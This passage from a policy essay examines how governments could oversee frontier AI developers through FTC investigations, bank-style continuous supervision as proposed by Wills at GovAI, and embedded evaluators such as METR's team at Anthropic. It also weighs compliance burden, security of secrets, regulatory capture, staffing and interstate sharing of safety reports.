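A compulsory investigation can go ahead without an employee coming forward or the company agreeing to it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to produce documents and testimony. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Unlike an invited evaluator, the agency can set its own questions and seek a court order if a company refuses to answer.

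The FTC's powers suit some gaps better than others. If a company told the public that an internal test had gone well, investigators could check its internal messages to find out whether it knew the statement was false. They would have less reason to collect a monthly list of every model in use. Investigations also tend to start after something has gone wrong, and agencies usually keep the evidence confidential until they bring a case. The AI Office might therefore learn nothing from the FTC for years.

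### Continuous supervision

Bank supervisors examine banks even when they don't suspect a breach. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills and published by GovAI, proposes the same approach for AI. A law would forbid companies to train models with more than a certain amount of compute unless they accepted supervision, which would give officials the kind of access that bank supervisors have.

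Wills describes a gradual process in which supervisors would start with regular reports on a company's activities, safety measures and test results, and ask for more if something worried them. They could begin by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

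Having a supervisor regularly attend a developer's meetings would address a weakness of formal requests like the European Commission's, which depend on officials knowing what to ask for. The supervisor might hear about an unreleased model before any law required a report on it. The supervisor could also act on that information, whereas evaluators such as METR can only publish their findings.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has compared its evaluators with bank examiners, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners, however, work for the government, and the bank can't make them leave. The Federal Reserve assigns 15 to 20 people to each large bank, while METR has six at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access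 to assess AI risks* that such a small team would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

Wills accepts that officials might use their discretion arbitrarily, or leave companies unsure how to comply. Written reasons, a right of appeal and a clear legal limit on which risks the supervisor may examine would make both less likely. These safeguards would also slow decisions, so a supervisor would need a separate power to act quickly in emergencies.

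### Burden, secrets, incumbents and staffing

All of this would take developers' time, but a law can limit the burden by applying only to the few companies with the most capable models and by asking first for records they already keep. Wills adds that supervisors could reward openness with lighter oversight. The ranking calculation also limits the burden, since a supervisor shouldn't demand evidence that costs more than it could save. The most wasteful outcome would be for the AI Office, two American states and several evaluators to request the same figures in slightly different forms.

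Security is a harder problem, because a supervisor that held the secrets of every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies and thieves. It could reduce the risk by collecting less and reading the most sensitive records on the developer's own equipment, as METR does at Anthropic. METR also keeps that work from its other staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The supervisor would still need a copy of any evidence it might use in court, so some secrets would have to leave the developer's premises.

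Critics also suspect large AI companies of wanting regulation that keeps out competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that lobbied for new rules while seeking exemptions from competition law, and warned of "moat digging", according to Mondaq. Revenue thresholds like those in California and New York exempt small firms from the heaviest duties, but the EU has no such threshold. Audit rules could also favor large companies if they required every developer to pay for a permanent team of evaluators, which Google could afford far more easily than a company with one model and 40 employees.

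Supervisors may also have too few skilled staff. AI companies pay far more than governments, and officials who hope to work for them later may hesitate to be strict. Wills replies that government can offer the chance to serve the public and real authority over decisions. People move in both directions. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before officials can join a company they supervised would help protect the supervisor's independence, though they might make recruitment harder.

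AI tools can help a small staff read more, but they can't yet replace the staff. The Hugging Face investigators found their own AI agents unreliable, so a supervisor using such tools would need people to check a sample of the tools' work, including records marked as harmless.

States could also share the work of reviewing developers' reports. Keshav Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York pass confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A state with two AI specialists could then read the same report and might notice a problem that New York had missed. Each extra recipient would also increase the risk of a leak, so New York might share the full text only with states that met its security standards and send the others a summary.
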